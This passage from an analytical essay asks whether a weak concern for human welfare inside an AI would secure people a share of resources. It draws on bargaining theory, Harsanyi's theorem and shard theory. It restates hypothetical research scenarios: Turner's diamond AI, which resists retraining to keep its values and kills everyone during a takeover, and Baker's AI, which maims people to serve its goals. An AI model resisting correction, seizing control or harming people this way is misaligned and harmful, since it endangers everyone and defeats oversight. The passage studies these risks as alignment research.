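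A bargaining model of moral uncertainty needs a disagreement point, but there is no fact about what moral theories would do if talks failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three candidates: the worst available outcome for each theory, a lottery weighted by credence, and doing nothing. The bargain is the same as the weighted lottery if there are only two basic options, any lottery between them is allowed, and the disagreement point is each theory's worst outcome. In that case, a theory with 1% credence gets a 1% chance of its favourite option.

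A good compromise option can improve the outcome, but it helps a very weak party less than one might hope. In one example, each theory scores its own favourite at 1 and the other's at 0, and both score a third option at 0.7. The bargain selects the third option if each theory has a credence of at least 0.3. If one theory has a credence of only 0.01, the same formula selects the compromise with a probability of about 3%, and otherwise selects the stronger theory's favourite.

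The two approaches differ most over fanaticism, in which a theory that a person hardly believes controls their choices because its stakes are so high. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a woman who is almost sure that insects can't suffer. But about 10^19 insects are alive at any time, more than a billion for every person, so she devotes nearly all her time, money and energy to them. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness can support her decision. Nash bargaining ignores the scale of a theory's scores, so raising a theory's stakes doesn't by itself give it more influence.

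Critics of fanaticism, in which a view with little weight decides the outcome because its stakes are so large, consider it a fault in a theory of moral uncertainty. But it is one of the few ways a minor value inside an AI can win a weighted sum, and a bargaining rule that resists fanaticism removes that chance.

The resistance is only partial, because the outcome depends heavily on the disagreement point. Suppose two options each score 1 on one theory and 0 on the other, and the weaker theory has 1% credence. If disagreement would leave the weaker theory at 0 and the stronger one at −100, the bargain selects the weaker theory's preferred option outright, because a breakdown would be so much worse for the stronger theory.

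In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's most damaging example, Jenny has two unrelated decisions to make. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She gives equal credence to two theories, which score the combinations as follows.

| Jenny's choices | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
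| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If the theories bargain over both decisions together, with their worst outcomes on the Pareto frontier as the disagreement point, they choose the second row, and each gets its way on the issue it cares about more. If they bargain over each decision separately, they can only toss a coin each time. Each theory's expected score is then 0, and Jenny has a one-in-four chance of ending up in the third row, which both theories dislike. A weighted sum gives the same answer either way, as long as each theory's scores for separate issues add up. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that under the bargaining approach, the verdict depends on how one happens to divide up the decisions.

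Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the size of the bargain need not be arbitrary, because a person should consider all the plans they are capable of deciding on now. Jenny can easily decide both questions together, so she should, even though she can't plan her whole life. On this view, the problem would shrink as an agent's planning improved. A superintelligence might be able to decide how to use all the stars at once, which would give a small delegation far more to trade than it would have in any human's moral parliament.

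They also propose a disagreement point modelled on a market. Each theory owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in it, and spends that share as it likes unless it can make a better deal. Suppose a donor has 60% credence in a theory that favours deworming pills and 40% in one that favours soup kitchens, and each theory values a dollar spent on its own cause five times as much as a dollar spent on the other. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness sends all the money to deworming, while the market sends 60% there and 40% to the soup kitchens.

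The market departs from proportional shares when doing so benefits both theories. If one theory favors funding fertility treatment and the other favors funding contraception, two equal donations would cancel out. Both theories assign some value to bed nets against malaria, so their representatives agree to spend all the money on those.

If an AI's values owned its resources in this way, human welfare would get a share of at least 0.01 in the opening example. The hopeful argument needs this result, but the market model assumes the ownership that produces it. A donor can adopt that assumption as a fair way to act under doubt, but the theory doesn't explain why an AI whose behaviour was already controlled by a dominant term would respect a weaker value's ownership.

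Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also doubt that Nash bargaining captures why people like to split their resources. Many donors want to divide their money between causes, and few would be just as happy to send it all to one cause chosen by a weighted coin, but the Nash rule treats the two options as equally good. In their 2019 draft, they tentatively preferred a version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness that uses the spread of each theory's scores to put the theories on a common scale. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves, 2024), leaves open which approach is better.

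### What people call the best compromise

Much of this dispute rests on philosophers' intuitions about particular cases. Moore and colleagues asked a wider group of people to judge compromises in scenarios where maximizing the sum and maximizing the Nash product lead to different choices.

Each scenario described three health proposals and their effects on three equally large groups. In one scenario, one proposal cut the average cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two, while another cut it by $51 for all three. The uneven proposal has the higher sum (203 against 153), but the equal one has the higher product (132,651 against 10,201). Other scenarios concerned waiting times, travel times or years of life. Participants chose the "best compromise" from the three proposals, so random guessing would pick any given one a third of the time.

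The participants were crowdworkers in the United States who had passed a chart-reading test. Only 646 of 3,239 candidates passed. Each condition had 102 participants. Some saw only the numbers, and others also saw a chart whose areas represented the sum, a three-dimensional chart whose volumes represented the product, or both charts.

When the two rules disagreed, people mostly agreed with the product. With both charts, 158 of 216 answers (73%) matched the product and 24 (11%) matched the sum. With numbers alone, 116 (54%) matched the product and 37 (17%) matched the sum. Participants also clearly favored the product when they saw only one of the charts, including the one designed to illustrate the sum.

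The numbers-only result calls for some caution, because people apparently found the bare numbers hard to use. In the control questions, where both rules favoured the same proposal, only 56 of 132 answers (42%) picked that proposal with no chart, compared with 100 (76%) with two charts.

Moore and colleagues also tested a sum with a penalty for inequality. Participants preferred the product wherever the two rules disagreed, but at two moderate settings of the penalty the rules never disagreed in the scenarios tested, so both fit the answers equally well. The experiment shows that people dislike leaving one of three equal groups with almost nothing. Because the groups were equal in size, it doesn't test whether people would give a party with 1% of the weight 1% of the resources.

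Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to language models from 2023 and early 2024, replacing the charts with written descriptions of the calculations. When the rules disagreed, GPT-4 chose the proposal ranked highest by the product in 60 to 67 of 72 cases, depending on the description, and never chose the one ranked highest by the sum. Claude 3 Opus was almost as consistent. GPT-3.5 favored the product less reliably, and the older davinci-002 answered at about chance level.

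GPT-4 did much worse when both rules favoured the same proposal. It picked that proposal in only 16 to 18 of 40 cases, which is not clearly better than guessing, except when the prompt described only the product, where it picked it in 26. It could usually find the largest sum or product when asked directly. It probably wasn't calculating the product when it chose the proposal with the largest product in the other scenarios.

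## Whether a rational agent must turn its values into a weighted sum

An AI that starts out dividing resources by bargaining among its values might not keep doing so. Many writers on AI expect a capable agent to end up maximizing the expected value of a single utility function, because an agent that doesn't will waste resources or let others exploit it. Under some further conditions, a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 implies that this function must be a weighted sum of the agent's separate values. On this view, the AI would eventually stop bargaining and give human welfare whatever share of resources maximizes the weighted sum.

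### Four axioms

The case for a single utility function rests on the theorem of von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. There are many versions of its axioms. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use four. One is transitivity, which rules out preferences that run in a circle. For an agent choosing between lotteries, the others come to this:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one as good as the other.
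- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still prefers A after someone mixes the same chance of a third lottery into both.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.

An agent that satisfies all four ranks lotteries by expected utility.

Most of the dispute is about the independence axiom. The usual argument for it is that only one of a lottery's possible results can occur, so what the agent would get if a coin landed heads shouldn't affect what it wants if the coin lands tails. *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 essay, calls the other three axioms relatively uncontroversial and says that the theory's structure depends heavily on independence.

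### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, was concerned with how a society's preferences should depend on those of its members. With an AI in place of the society and its values in place of the members, his premises are:

1. Each value ranks lotteries in line with the four axioms.
2. The AI as a whole does so too.
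3. Whenever every value is indifferent between two lotteries, the AI is indifferent as well.

It follows that the AI maximizes a weighted sum of its values' utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove this with two people and some fruit, and their steps carry over to the opening example. Write U(a, b) for the AI's utility when people get a share a, the dominant term gets a share b and anything left over stays idle. Let U(0, 0) be 0, and compare two coin tosses:

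- On heads, people get 0.3 and the dominant term gets 0.7. On tails, neither gets anything.
- On heads, people get 0.3 and the dominant term gets nothing. On tails, the dominant term gets 0.7 and people get nothing.

Human welfare has an even chance of 0.3 in both, and the dominant term has an even chance of 0.7 in both. Neither value has a preference between the tosses, so by premise 3 the AI has none. Since it maximizes expected utility, the two tosses have the same expected utility, and therefore:

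U(0.3, 0.7) = U(0.3, 0) + U(0, 0.7)

The human-welfare term is also indifferent between a certain 0.3 and a 30% chance of the whole unit. If the dominant term gets nothing either way, the AI must be indifferent too, so U(0.3, 0) is 0.3 × U(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to the dominant term, which gives:

U(0.3, 0.7) = 0.3 × U(1, 0) + 0.7 × U(0, 1)

The weights are U(1, 0) and U(0, 1), the AI's utilities for a world spent entirely on people and a world spent entirely on everything else. The theorem doesn't determine how large they are. Premise 3 alone allows a weight to be zero or negative. Both are positive if the AI also prefers any lottery that is better for one value and no worse for the other.

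Harsanyi's own proof tacitly assumed that any result for one party can occur together with any result for another. This assumption fails when values compete for the same atoms, because they can't all be given everything. The proof above still works because resources in the example can be left idle, which makes all the combinations it needs possible. Later mathematicians proved the theorem without the assumption, though the weights may then not be unique.

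Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe two ways to resist the premises. The first, which Nash bargaining involves, is to deny the axioms, particularly independence. The second is to let the whole's preferences between lotteries differ from those its parts share, while still following the parts when they agree about outcomes that are certain.

### Tossing a coin for a prize that nobody can divide

Suppose the AI controls a prize it can't split, and each value scores 1 if it gets the prize and 0 if it doesn't. With equal bargaining power, giving the prize to either people or the dominant term has a Nash product of 0, since one score is always 0. A fair coin toss gives each an expected score of 0.5 and so has a product of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A Nash maximizer therefore strictly prefers the toss to either certain result.

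This breaks independence. The AI is indifferent between the two certain results, so swapping one for the other inside the toss shouldn't change how it ranks the toss. But the swap turns the toss into a certain result, which the AI ranks lower. Unequal bargaining power doesn't remove the violation. With powers of 0.01 and 0.99, the best lottery gives people a 1% chance of the prize and has a product of about 0.95, while both certain results still have a product of 0.

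The AI then has to hand over the prize. Suppose the dominant term won the toss. Handing over the prize would give a product of 0, while tossing again would give a product of 0.25, so the AI tosses again. It would do the same if people had won. If each toss used up 1% of the prize's remaining value, a hundred tosses would use up about 63% of the original value, and the AI would still prefer to toss again.

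The preference for a coin toss is familiar from debates about fairness. The economist Peter Diamond used it in 1967 as an objection to Harsanyi, and Segal, in *Randomization and Fairness Axioms and Objections*, illustrates the objection with two patients and one kidney. Each patient's utility is 1 with the kidney and 0 without it. The total is 1 whether the kidney is given to a particular patient or a coin decides, so a society that adds up utilities sees no advantage in the toss, which many people find strange.

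Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, argue that Diamond's preference is rationally permitted, though not required. They suggest that chances have diminishing value, so that a 50% chance of a good is worth more than half as much as the good itself. They also distinguish several ways of choosing over time. A myopic agent does whatever looks best at each moment, which here means tossing the coin forever. A resolute agent makes a plan and sticks to it. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and plans around them, which most decision theorists think rationality requires.

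Bradley and Stefánsson argue that even a sophisticated agent can prefer fair chances without acting inconsistently, but only if it rejects the principle that a choice should depend only on what could still happen. Someone who has just lost a fair toss had a chance that someone who was passed over did not, even if their futures look the same.

That point is persuasive for patients but less so for values, because a patient can have a claim to a fair chance and it is hard to see how a desire for data centres could. An AI might care about fairness among its own values, but that concern would be one more value, and something in its training would have to produce it.

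### Garrabrant's defence

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who studies idealized agents, rejects independence. In posts on what he calls geometric rationality, he considers an agent that has several utility functions and ranks lotteries by the weighted geometric mean of the functions' expected values. This is the weighted Nash product with the disagreement point at zero.

His example is a married couple choosing where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta, while Bob has a stronger preference for Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job in California, which would be wonderful for him but no better than Boston for her. Suppose Alice scores Atlanta at 3 and the other two places at 1, while Bob scores Atlanta at 1, Boston at 4 and California at 10.

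| Plan | Alice's expected score | Bob's expected score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 1.4 | 8.2 | 11.48 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 1 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

The couple would choose Boston if California were not a possibility, but when it is, they choose Atlanta as the fallback because Bob already does so well from the likely job. Adding the same chance of California to both options reverses their preference, which violates the independence axiom.

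The standard objection is that someone could exploit them by waiting until the job falls through and then offering, for a penny, to let them go to Boston instead of Atlanta. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse. They follow the policy they chose before they knew about the job, an approach that he and others call updateless, and Bob accepts a loss in this world because he did well in others. An AI that reasoned this way would toss its coin only once.

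Critics objected that an ordinary utility function can produce the same choices if it treats "Atlanta after losing the job" as a different outcome from plain Atlanta. They also objected that if Bob could compensate Alice for moving, the two could find an arrangement they both liked better. Garrabrant answered that he had deliberately picked a decision too big for such compensation.

An updateless bargain can also treat actual people badly. Suppose that, before the AI knows its situation, there is a 1% chance that all the resources will be useless to the dominant term, in which case people will get everything. Otherwise the opening example applies. That 1% chance already gives human welfare an expected score of 0.01. The plan with the highest weighted Nash product gives people nothing in the other 99% of cases, because across all the possible worlds they have had their proportional share.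 (If people get a share y in those cases, the quantity to maximize is (0.01 + 0.99y)^0.01 × (0.99(1 − y))^0.99, and it is largest at y = 0.)

### A coherent agent that gives people a hundredth

An AI can avoid the dispute over independence and still divide its resources. Suppose it maximizes the expected value of this function, where x is the share that people finally receive:

0.01 ln x + 0.99 ln(1 − x)

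The best certain division is x = 0.01, just as in the weighted Nash bargain. But because the logarithm applies to final shares and not to expected scores, the AI ranks lotteries by expected utility. It never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its results, and nobody can lead it in circles. (As written, the function breaks the continuity axiom at a share of zero, where the logarithm is minus infinity. Adding a millionth to each share before taking the logarithm repairs this and lowers people's share by only about a millionth.)

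So coherence alone doesn't force a corner solution. Which of Harsanyi's premises this AI gives up depends on how its values rank lotteries. If human welfare has constant returns, it is indifferent between a guaranteed share of 0.01 and a coin toss between 0.002 and 0.018. The dominant term is also indifferent, because its expected share is 0.99 either way. But the AI prefers the guaranteed share, which has a utility of about −0.0560, to the toss, which has an expected utility of about −0.0611, so it violates premise 3.

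The AI would turn down the toss even if it also came with 0.4% more resources for each value, whichever way the coin landed. Accepting that offer would raise both values' expected scores, so refusing many such offers would leave both scores lower than they could have been. An outsider couldn't exploit the AI, but someone who cared only about its values' expected scores would think it was managing them badly.

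If the AI instead ranks lotteries over each value's share by the expected logarithm of that share, it satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises. It then maximizes the kind of weighted sum he described, and people still get a hundredth of the resources.

The economist Amartya Sen made a related objection to Harsanyi, that the utilities in the theorem encode attitudes to risk and need not increase linearly with well-being. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, if utility flattens out as well-being rises, the same premises lead to extra concern for those who are worse off rather than a plain sum of well-being. For the AI, the corner solution requires risk neutrality over each value's share of resources, and none of the axioms implies that.

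A value inside an AI may not have any attitude to lotteries apart from the AI's own. We can ask Alice which gamble she would take, but a learned influence on behaviour may only push toward particular outcomes, without any fact about whether it favours a gamble over a sure hundredth of the universe. In that case one could attribute either linear or logarithmic utilities to it, and Harsanyi's premises would do little to constrain what the AI does.

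### Recording a bargain as weights or as shares

Suppose the values have constant returns, they bargain and settle on 0.01 for people, and the AI then wants to make the agreement its permanent goal. If that goal has to be a weighted sum, its weights must make the agreed division optimal. For a weighted Nash bargain, each value's weight should be its bargaining power divided by its gain, which is the rate at which the logarithm of the Nash product rises as that value gets slightly more.

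The weight on human welfare is 0.01/0.01 = 1, and the weight on the dominant term is 0.99/0.99 = 1. The new goal is therefore to maximize x + (1 − x), where x is people's share. This total is 1 whatever x is, so the AI had a definite agreement and is now indifferent among all divisions. If human welfare then becomes 1% harder to provide, the total becomes 0.99x + (1 − x), or 1 − 0.01x, and people's share drops to zero. If it becomes 1% easier, they get everything. An agreement recorded as a share ("people get one hundredth of the resources") would stay the same after either change.

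In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two parties, such as two nations or a couple buying a domestic robot, who jointly obtain a machine that will act for both. If the machine can randomize between policies, every policy on the Pareto frontier maximizes some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities. But when part of the frontier is flat, the weights that select that part don't determine which point on it to choose. The opening example is a case where the whole frontier is flat. Critch suggests adjusting the utility functions slightly so that the frontier curves and the weights select a single point. The AI with logarithmic scores does something similar with a much larger adjustment.

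Weights do have an advantage over fixed shares under uncertainty. Suppose the values bargain before anyone knows k_h, the good that a unit of resources does for people, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. A unit of resources always adds 1 to the dominant term's score. If people get a fixed share of 0.01, the expected scores are 0.01 for human welfare and 0.99 for the dominant term. If the bargain instead sets weights of 1 for human welfare and 1.49 for the dominant term, people get everything when k_h is above 1.49, which has a 1% chance, and nothing otherwise. The dominant term's expected score is still 0.99, but human welfare's rises to about 0.015, because people get resources only when resources do them the most good.

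Bargaining between two values with constant returns would therefore set weights rather than shares, and only the human-welfare term would gain. But people would get nothing in 99 cases out of 100. Anyone who mainly wants people to survive should hope for a contract that sets shares, even though a linear concern for human welfare is better served by one that sets weights.

### When the parties disagree about the facts

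Critch's main result is about parties with different beliefs. For example, Alice and Bob have a robot that is about to divide a cake for them. Each scores no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint and a 10% chance that it will show a green one, and Bob believes the reverse. Both know they disagree, and neither wants to change their mind.

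If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake on red and Bob the whole cake on green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second plan, which amounts to a bet. Critch proves that a robot with fixed weights on Alice's and Bob's expected utilities can't carry out this plan, and that any such robot is worse in expectation than the bet for at least one of them.

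A robot on the Pareto frontier has to multiply each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the robot has seen. If the weights start equal, seeing a red tint changes the ratio to 9 to 1 in Alice's favor, and the robot gives her the cake. Over time, whoever predicts the robot's observations better gets more of what they want. If the parties share all their beliefs, the weights never change and Critch's formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

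An AI presumably uses the same beliefs about the world for all its values, so Harsanyi's version applies. But training might tie its concern for people to a separate set of expectations, for instance about how the world responds to kindness. If each new observation were only 80% as probable under those expectations as under the dominant term's, ten observations would cut the human-welfare term's weight from 0.01 to about 0.001. The AI might experience this as learning something about ethics. Critch similarly suggests that when people shift between outlooks in this way, it may feel to them like finding the answer to a moral question.

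### Mergers and contracts

Dai suggested that AIs wanting to cooperate might find it more efficient to merge than to trade. They would build a new AI that maximizes a weighted combination of their utility functions, and give it everything they own. He later added that they could do this without writing the functions out, by isolating the parts of their neural networks that encode the functions and having the new AI optimize a weighted average of those parts' outputs. However, they would probably have to understand those parts to agree on the weights.

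He also found a case in which this doesn't work. One AI wants paperclips and another wants staples, and each scores 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item and 0 otherwise. A merged AI would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, however small the difference, so the AI with the worse odds would refuse to merge. Both might accept a successor that gave each goal about an even chance, but an expected utility maximizer can't strictly prefer that mixture to both of the outcomes it mixes. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might agree to merge only into an "irrational" one.

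A reader offered a way around this. The AIs could toss a coin that both trust, then build a successor that is an ordinary maximizer of the winner's goal. Bargaining is then only a stage, after which the losing side has no influence. If human welfare had a 1% chance of winning such a toss, it would nearly always lose, and the AI that resulted from a loss would have no concern for people.

John Wentworth and David Lorell reach a similar conclusion in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), starting from a committee whose members can each veto a change. Wentworth had argued four years earlier that such a committee is a stable alternative to a single utility maximizer, but an objection from Nate Soares changed his mind.

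In one example, John and David share a pizza and can swap it only if both agree. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least. In between, John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy, while David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. John vetoes any swap from mushroom or pepperoni to anchovy, and David vetoes the reverse swaps, so as a pair they have incomplete preferences. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to give anchovy the same value as both mushroom and pepperoni, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

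The vetoes harm both John and David. If they start with mushroom and the next offer is anchovy, they refuse it and lose a possible route to pepperoni. So they sign a contract under which each gives up his veto with some probability. They choose the two probabilities so that anchovy is as likely a final result as before, but pepperoni becomes more likely and mushroom less likely, which they both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such contracts remain worth signing until the pair has a complete ranking and acts as a single utility maximizer.

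They list several gaps in the argument. It assumes that John and David have the same beliefs about future offers, and it treats them as short-sighted when they swap but far-sighted when they sign a contract. Critics added that contracts take effort to make, and that parties with private information can't always reach an efficient deal. Another objection was that a single agent with incomplete preferences, and no separate parties inside it, can avoid any course of action that is predictably worse by its own lights than another, so it has no reason to sign a contract. John and David do have a reason, because each of them has complete preferences.

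Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that returns are constant, because the utility function it produces only ranks outcomes. An AI whose values began with vetoes over one unit of resources could sign a contract that ranked giving people a 0.01 share highest, and it would be as much a single maximizer as an AI that gave them nothing.

### Ngo's case for lasting coalitions

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that a capable agent may remain a coalition. His earlier essay *Coalitional agency* gives one reason. He had previously argued that as AIs grow more intelligent, their goals become more systematic, until an AI maximizes a single goal. But this process might stop because an AI has reason to protect its present goals, which it is less likely to achieve if it loses them.

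Ngo's 2025 proposal begins with Harsanyi's theorem and two agents who each want as much cake as possible. If they merge into one expected utility maximizer, the result is again a corner solution in which one of them gets all the cake, unless their weights are equal, in which case the tiniest incentive can sway the result. They could toss a coin for the cake instead, but the loser would then have a strong incentive to break the agreement. Ngo takes these results as hints that expected utility maximization is the wrong theory of how agents combine.

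He also points out that someone has to discover the utilities before adding them up. A party that exaggerates its needs gets more from a weighted sum, so the parties can't rely on one another's reports. He therefore expects them to prefer procedures in which each does best by being honest, such as letting one person cut the cake and the other choose. The parties could also vote, or each control a different kind of decision. Such procedures apply even to choices that nobody foresaw, whereas a bargain over outcomes would have to cover every situation in advance. In his sketch of a full agent, subagents trade in a prediction market to settle beliefs, bid in auctions to carry out plans, and vote on goals by something like Newberry and Ord's lottery. He calls the work vague and tentative.

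Critics defended the weighted sum. One wrote that an agent with truly linear preferences would gladly merge into a maximizer that gave all the cake to whichever party took fewer resources to supply, since each party would expect more cake that way. Weights had the same advantage over shares when k_h was uncertain. Ngo agreed with the arithmetic but replied that such a merger gives each party a reason to lie about how many resources it takes to supply, and to leave once it learns that it will get no cake.

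His reply is strongest for separate agents with private information. A superintelligence that could read its own values directly would have less need to rely on reports from them, and a value that controlled no resources of its own could not leave the coalition. Ngo himself expects coalitions and single-minded planners to behave alike at the limit of perfect planning, but he places that limit far beyond what he would call superintelligence, at the point where an AI can plan in the real world as precisely as the best chess programs plan in chess.

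Another critic worried that a coalition could collapse if its members chose a leader at random. Ngo answered that choosing a leader at random is very far from the Pareto frontier. That is true when some plan would serve several members well. In the opening example there is no such plan, so choosing at random is on the frontier, and the human-welfare term has a 1% chance of becoming the leader.

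## How shard theory says learned values combine

Arguments about coherence concern what an agent should do with values it already has. Shard theory, the research programme behind the hopeful argument of 2022, describes how training produces those values and how they affect an AI's choices before the AI has examined or reorganized them. At that stage, the AI may not have a utility function and its values may conflict. What people eventually get depends on how these values, or shards, interact.

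### From reward to shard

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner first worked out the theory for humans. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward in the brain, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a friendship shard, which influences their decisions in situations similar to those where the rewards occurred.

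The shard favours the friend's company, not the reward. Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* gives the example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade. He acts out of loyalty that past rewards built, not to maximize his future rewards. Turner compares a training signal to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. On this view, when developers reward an AI for helping people, they strengthen whatever computations produced the help, which may or may not amount to caring about people.

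A shard can consist of thousands of small rules. In a candy shard that Turner describes, one rule makes a hungry person salivate on hearing the word "candy", and another sets candy as a goal when the person is hungry, their blood sugar is low and candy is within reach. Someone who lost the first rule would still value candy. Turner argues that maximizing such a shard makes no literal sense, because the shard need not assign a number to every outcome. Weighted sums and Nash products both start from such numbers.

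Shards affect decisions through bids, which make the AI more or less likely to adopt a plan. The alignment researcher Lawrence Chan, who condensed the theory into nine theses in December 2022, explains that shards influence a planner in ways that have worked before, rather than choosing actions directly. For example, a baby's juice shard might bring juice to mind in situations where thinking of juice has usually led to drinking some. According to Chan, the theory makes no specific claims about what form bids take, how much weight each shard has or how the bids combine into an action.

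### The diamond story

Turner's fullest account of how shards turn into settled goals is his 2022 post about training an AI to make diamonds. He chose diamonds to avoid the complexity of human values, and his story doesn't require the AI to leave humans alive.

The developers start with a model that already understands the everyday world. They reward it for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching other objects, such as sapphires or chairs, until it has a diamond shard. Then they give it harder tasks, including chess games and mazes, with a diamond at the end of each. The diamond shard contributes to success in all these tasks, so it becomes active in most situations. The model also acquires a shard for seeking power, some for playing games, and weak ones for reward and human approval.

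As the AI grows more capable, it begins to understand its own training and sees that further training could make it care less about diamonds. That would lead to fewer diamonds, so it tries to prevent the change. Turner points out that the AI now has its own alignment problem, because a new environment might activate different shards, or one shard might cause the AI to modify itself in that shard's favour (an "internal coup"). As it kills everyone and takes over the world, the AI might protect its values by limiting how strongly each shard can activate and by setting tripwires that restore an earlier version of itself if its values drift.

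In the last stage, the values handshake, the AI finds that its shards work against each other. For example, it goes to look at nearby diamonds and misses a chance to acquire many more. It removes these conflicts and settles into what Turner calls a "reflectively stable, globally activated utility function". "Globally activated" means that the function guides every decision, whereas each shard guided only some. The AI then makes a vast number of diamonds, because the shards that pursued diamonds most aggressively already controlled its decisions.

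Turner doesn't specify what the weaker shards get from the handshake. One of them valued human approval, but it had failed to keep anyone alive, and everyone was dead by the time of the handshake. Turner never meant this AI to protect people, and valuing their approval is different from valuing their welfare. But the order of events matters for any AI with a weak concern for people, because that concern would have to restrain the AI during the takeover, before any handshake could guarantee it a share.

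### If the AI adds the bids

In the simplest rule, each shard bids a number on each plan and the AI adopts the plan with the highest total. In the opening example, a plan is a division that gives people a share x of the resources. If the human-welfare shard bids 0.01x and the dominant shard bids 0.99(1 − x), the total is a weighted sum and people get nothing. If the bids are 0.01 ln x and 0.99 ln(1 − x), people get a hundredth. If the human-welfare shard instead bids its full 0.01 for any plan under which people live well, and nothing extra for more stars, people get everything they need as long as that takes only a tiny fraction of the resources.

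The result therefore depends on how a shard's bids change with the amount on offer, which depends on training. A shard that formed through rewards for helping particular people has never faced a choice between a million new cities and two million. Nothing has trained it to bid twice as much for two million, so its bids may well level off. That would be good for people, but no one knows how a shard would behave so far outside its training.

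The diamond story also includes a less encouraging step, in which the developers offer the AI a choice between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five, and reward it for taking the gamble. Turner includes this step to make the AI more like a maximizer. The step selects against steeply diminishing returns, since an AI whose score rose with the square root of its diamonds would take the certain two (a score of 1.41, against an expected 1.12 for the gamble).

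With scores of the form c^(1−g)/(1−g), where a higher g means faster diminishing returns, the AI prefers the gamble only if g is below about 0.24. If both values had a g of 0.24 and human welfare had a weight of 0.01, people would get about five billionths of all resources, compared with about a tenth of a billionth at g = 0.2. Greenblatt's estimates suggest that the first amount would be ample for keeping everyone alive, but the second might not be. The AI's attitude to risk may also be different for galaxies than for five diamonds.

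Leon Lang describes a more mechanical version of addition in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*. Each shard produces a log-probability for each action, and the network adds these up. It then applies the softmax function, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its total. The AI usually takes the action with the highest total. Lang is undecided on whether real networks work this way and thinks researchers should look inside them to find out.

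Under softmax, the chance that people get something depends on the difference between the bids, not their ratio. Suppose the AI has only two plans, one that gives people everything and one that gives them nothing. If the bids are 0.01 and 0.99, people have a 27% chance of getting everything. If both bids are ten times as strong, that chance falls to about 0.006%, even though the ratio is still 99 to 1. A weight of 0.01 gives people a 1% chance only if the bids are the logarithms of the weights.

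### If a shard can block a plan

Shards can also bid against plans. If a single negative bid could stop a plan, every shard would have a veto, and bargaining would be a better model than a weighted sum. The disagreement point would presumably be the AI's behavior before the shards reached an agreement.

*Shard Theory* offers some support for the bargaining model. It suggests that shards in large networks may be sophisticated enough to be "well-modeled as playing negotiation games with each other". But Chan writes that by default shards do no planning or search of their own and only carry out strategies that reward has strengthened. A party to a Nash bargain has to compare gambles and consider what would happen without an agreement, and it is hard to see how a shard made up of a few thousand rules about candy could do either.

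Lang's version of addition does allow a kind of veto, because a log-probability has no lower limit. Suppose the dominant shard gives a plan that destroys Earth a probability of 0.9 and a plan that spares it a probability of 0.1. The human-welfare shard gives the first plan a probability of one in a million and the second nearly 1. Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the shards count equally, the plan that spares Earth wins with a score of about 0.1, against 0.0000009 for the plan that destroys it.

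If the log-probabilities are instead weighted by 0.01 for the human-welfare shard and 0.99 for the other shard, the plan that destroys Earth wins by 0.785 to 0.102. With so little weight, the human-welfare shard could block that plan only by giving it a probability below about 10^−94.

The protection a veto gives also depends on what triggers it. In *Pessimistic Shard Theory*, Garrett Baker imagines an AI that prevents deaths, makes diamonds and seeks power. The AI works out that it could make more diamonds and gain more power by removing everyone's arms and legs. This would also prevent some deaths, since people would get into fewer fights and jump off fewer bridges. None of the AI's shards bids against the plan, so the AI carries it out. Baker expects partial concern for people to go wrong in ways like this, because most things an AI could do with living people are bad for them.

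Even strong objections may apply only in some contexts. Nate Soares points out that people who could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one by one may still be able to drop a nuclear bomb.

### If each shard rules in its own context

Baker also sketched a toy model of context in *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, in which one shard favours eating doughnuts and another favours being thin. Each shard has a certain amount of bidding power in each context.

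| Context | Doughnut shard | Thinness shard |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut in the room | 10 | 1 |
| Doughnut in an adjacent room | 5 | 1 |
| Mirror in the room | 1 | 10 |
| Nothing remarkable | 1 | 1 |

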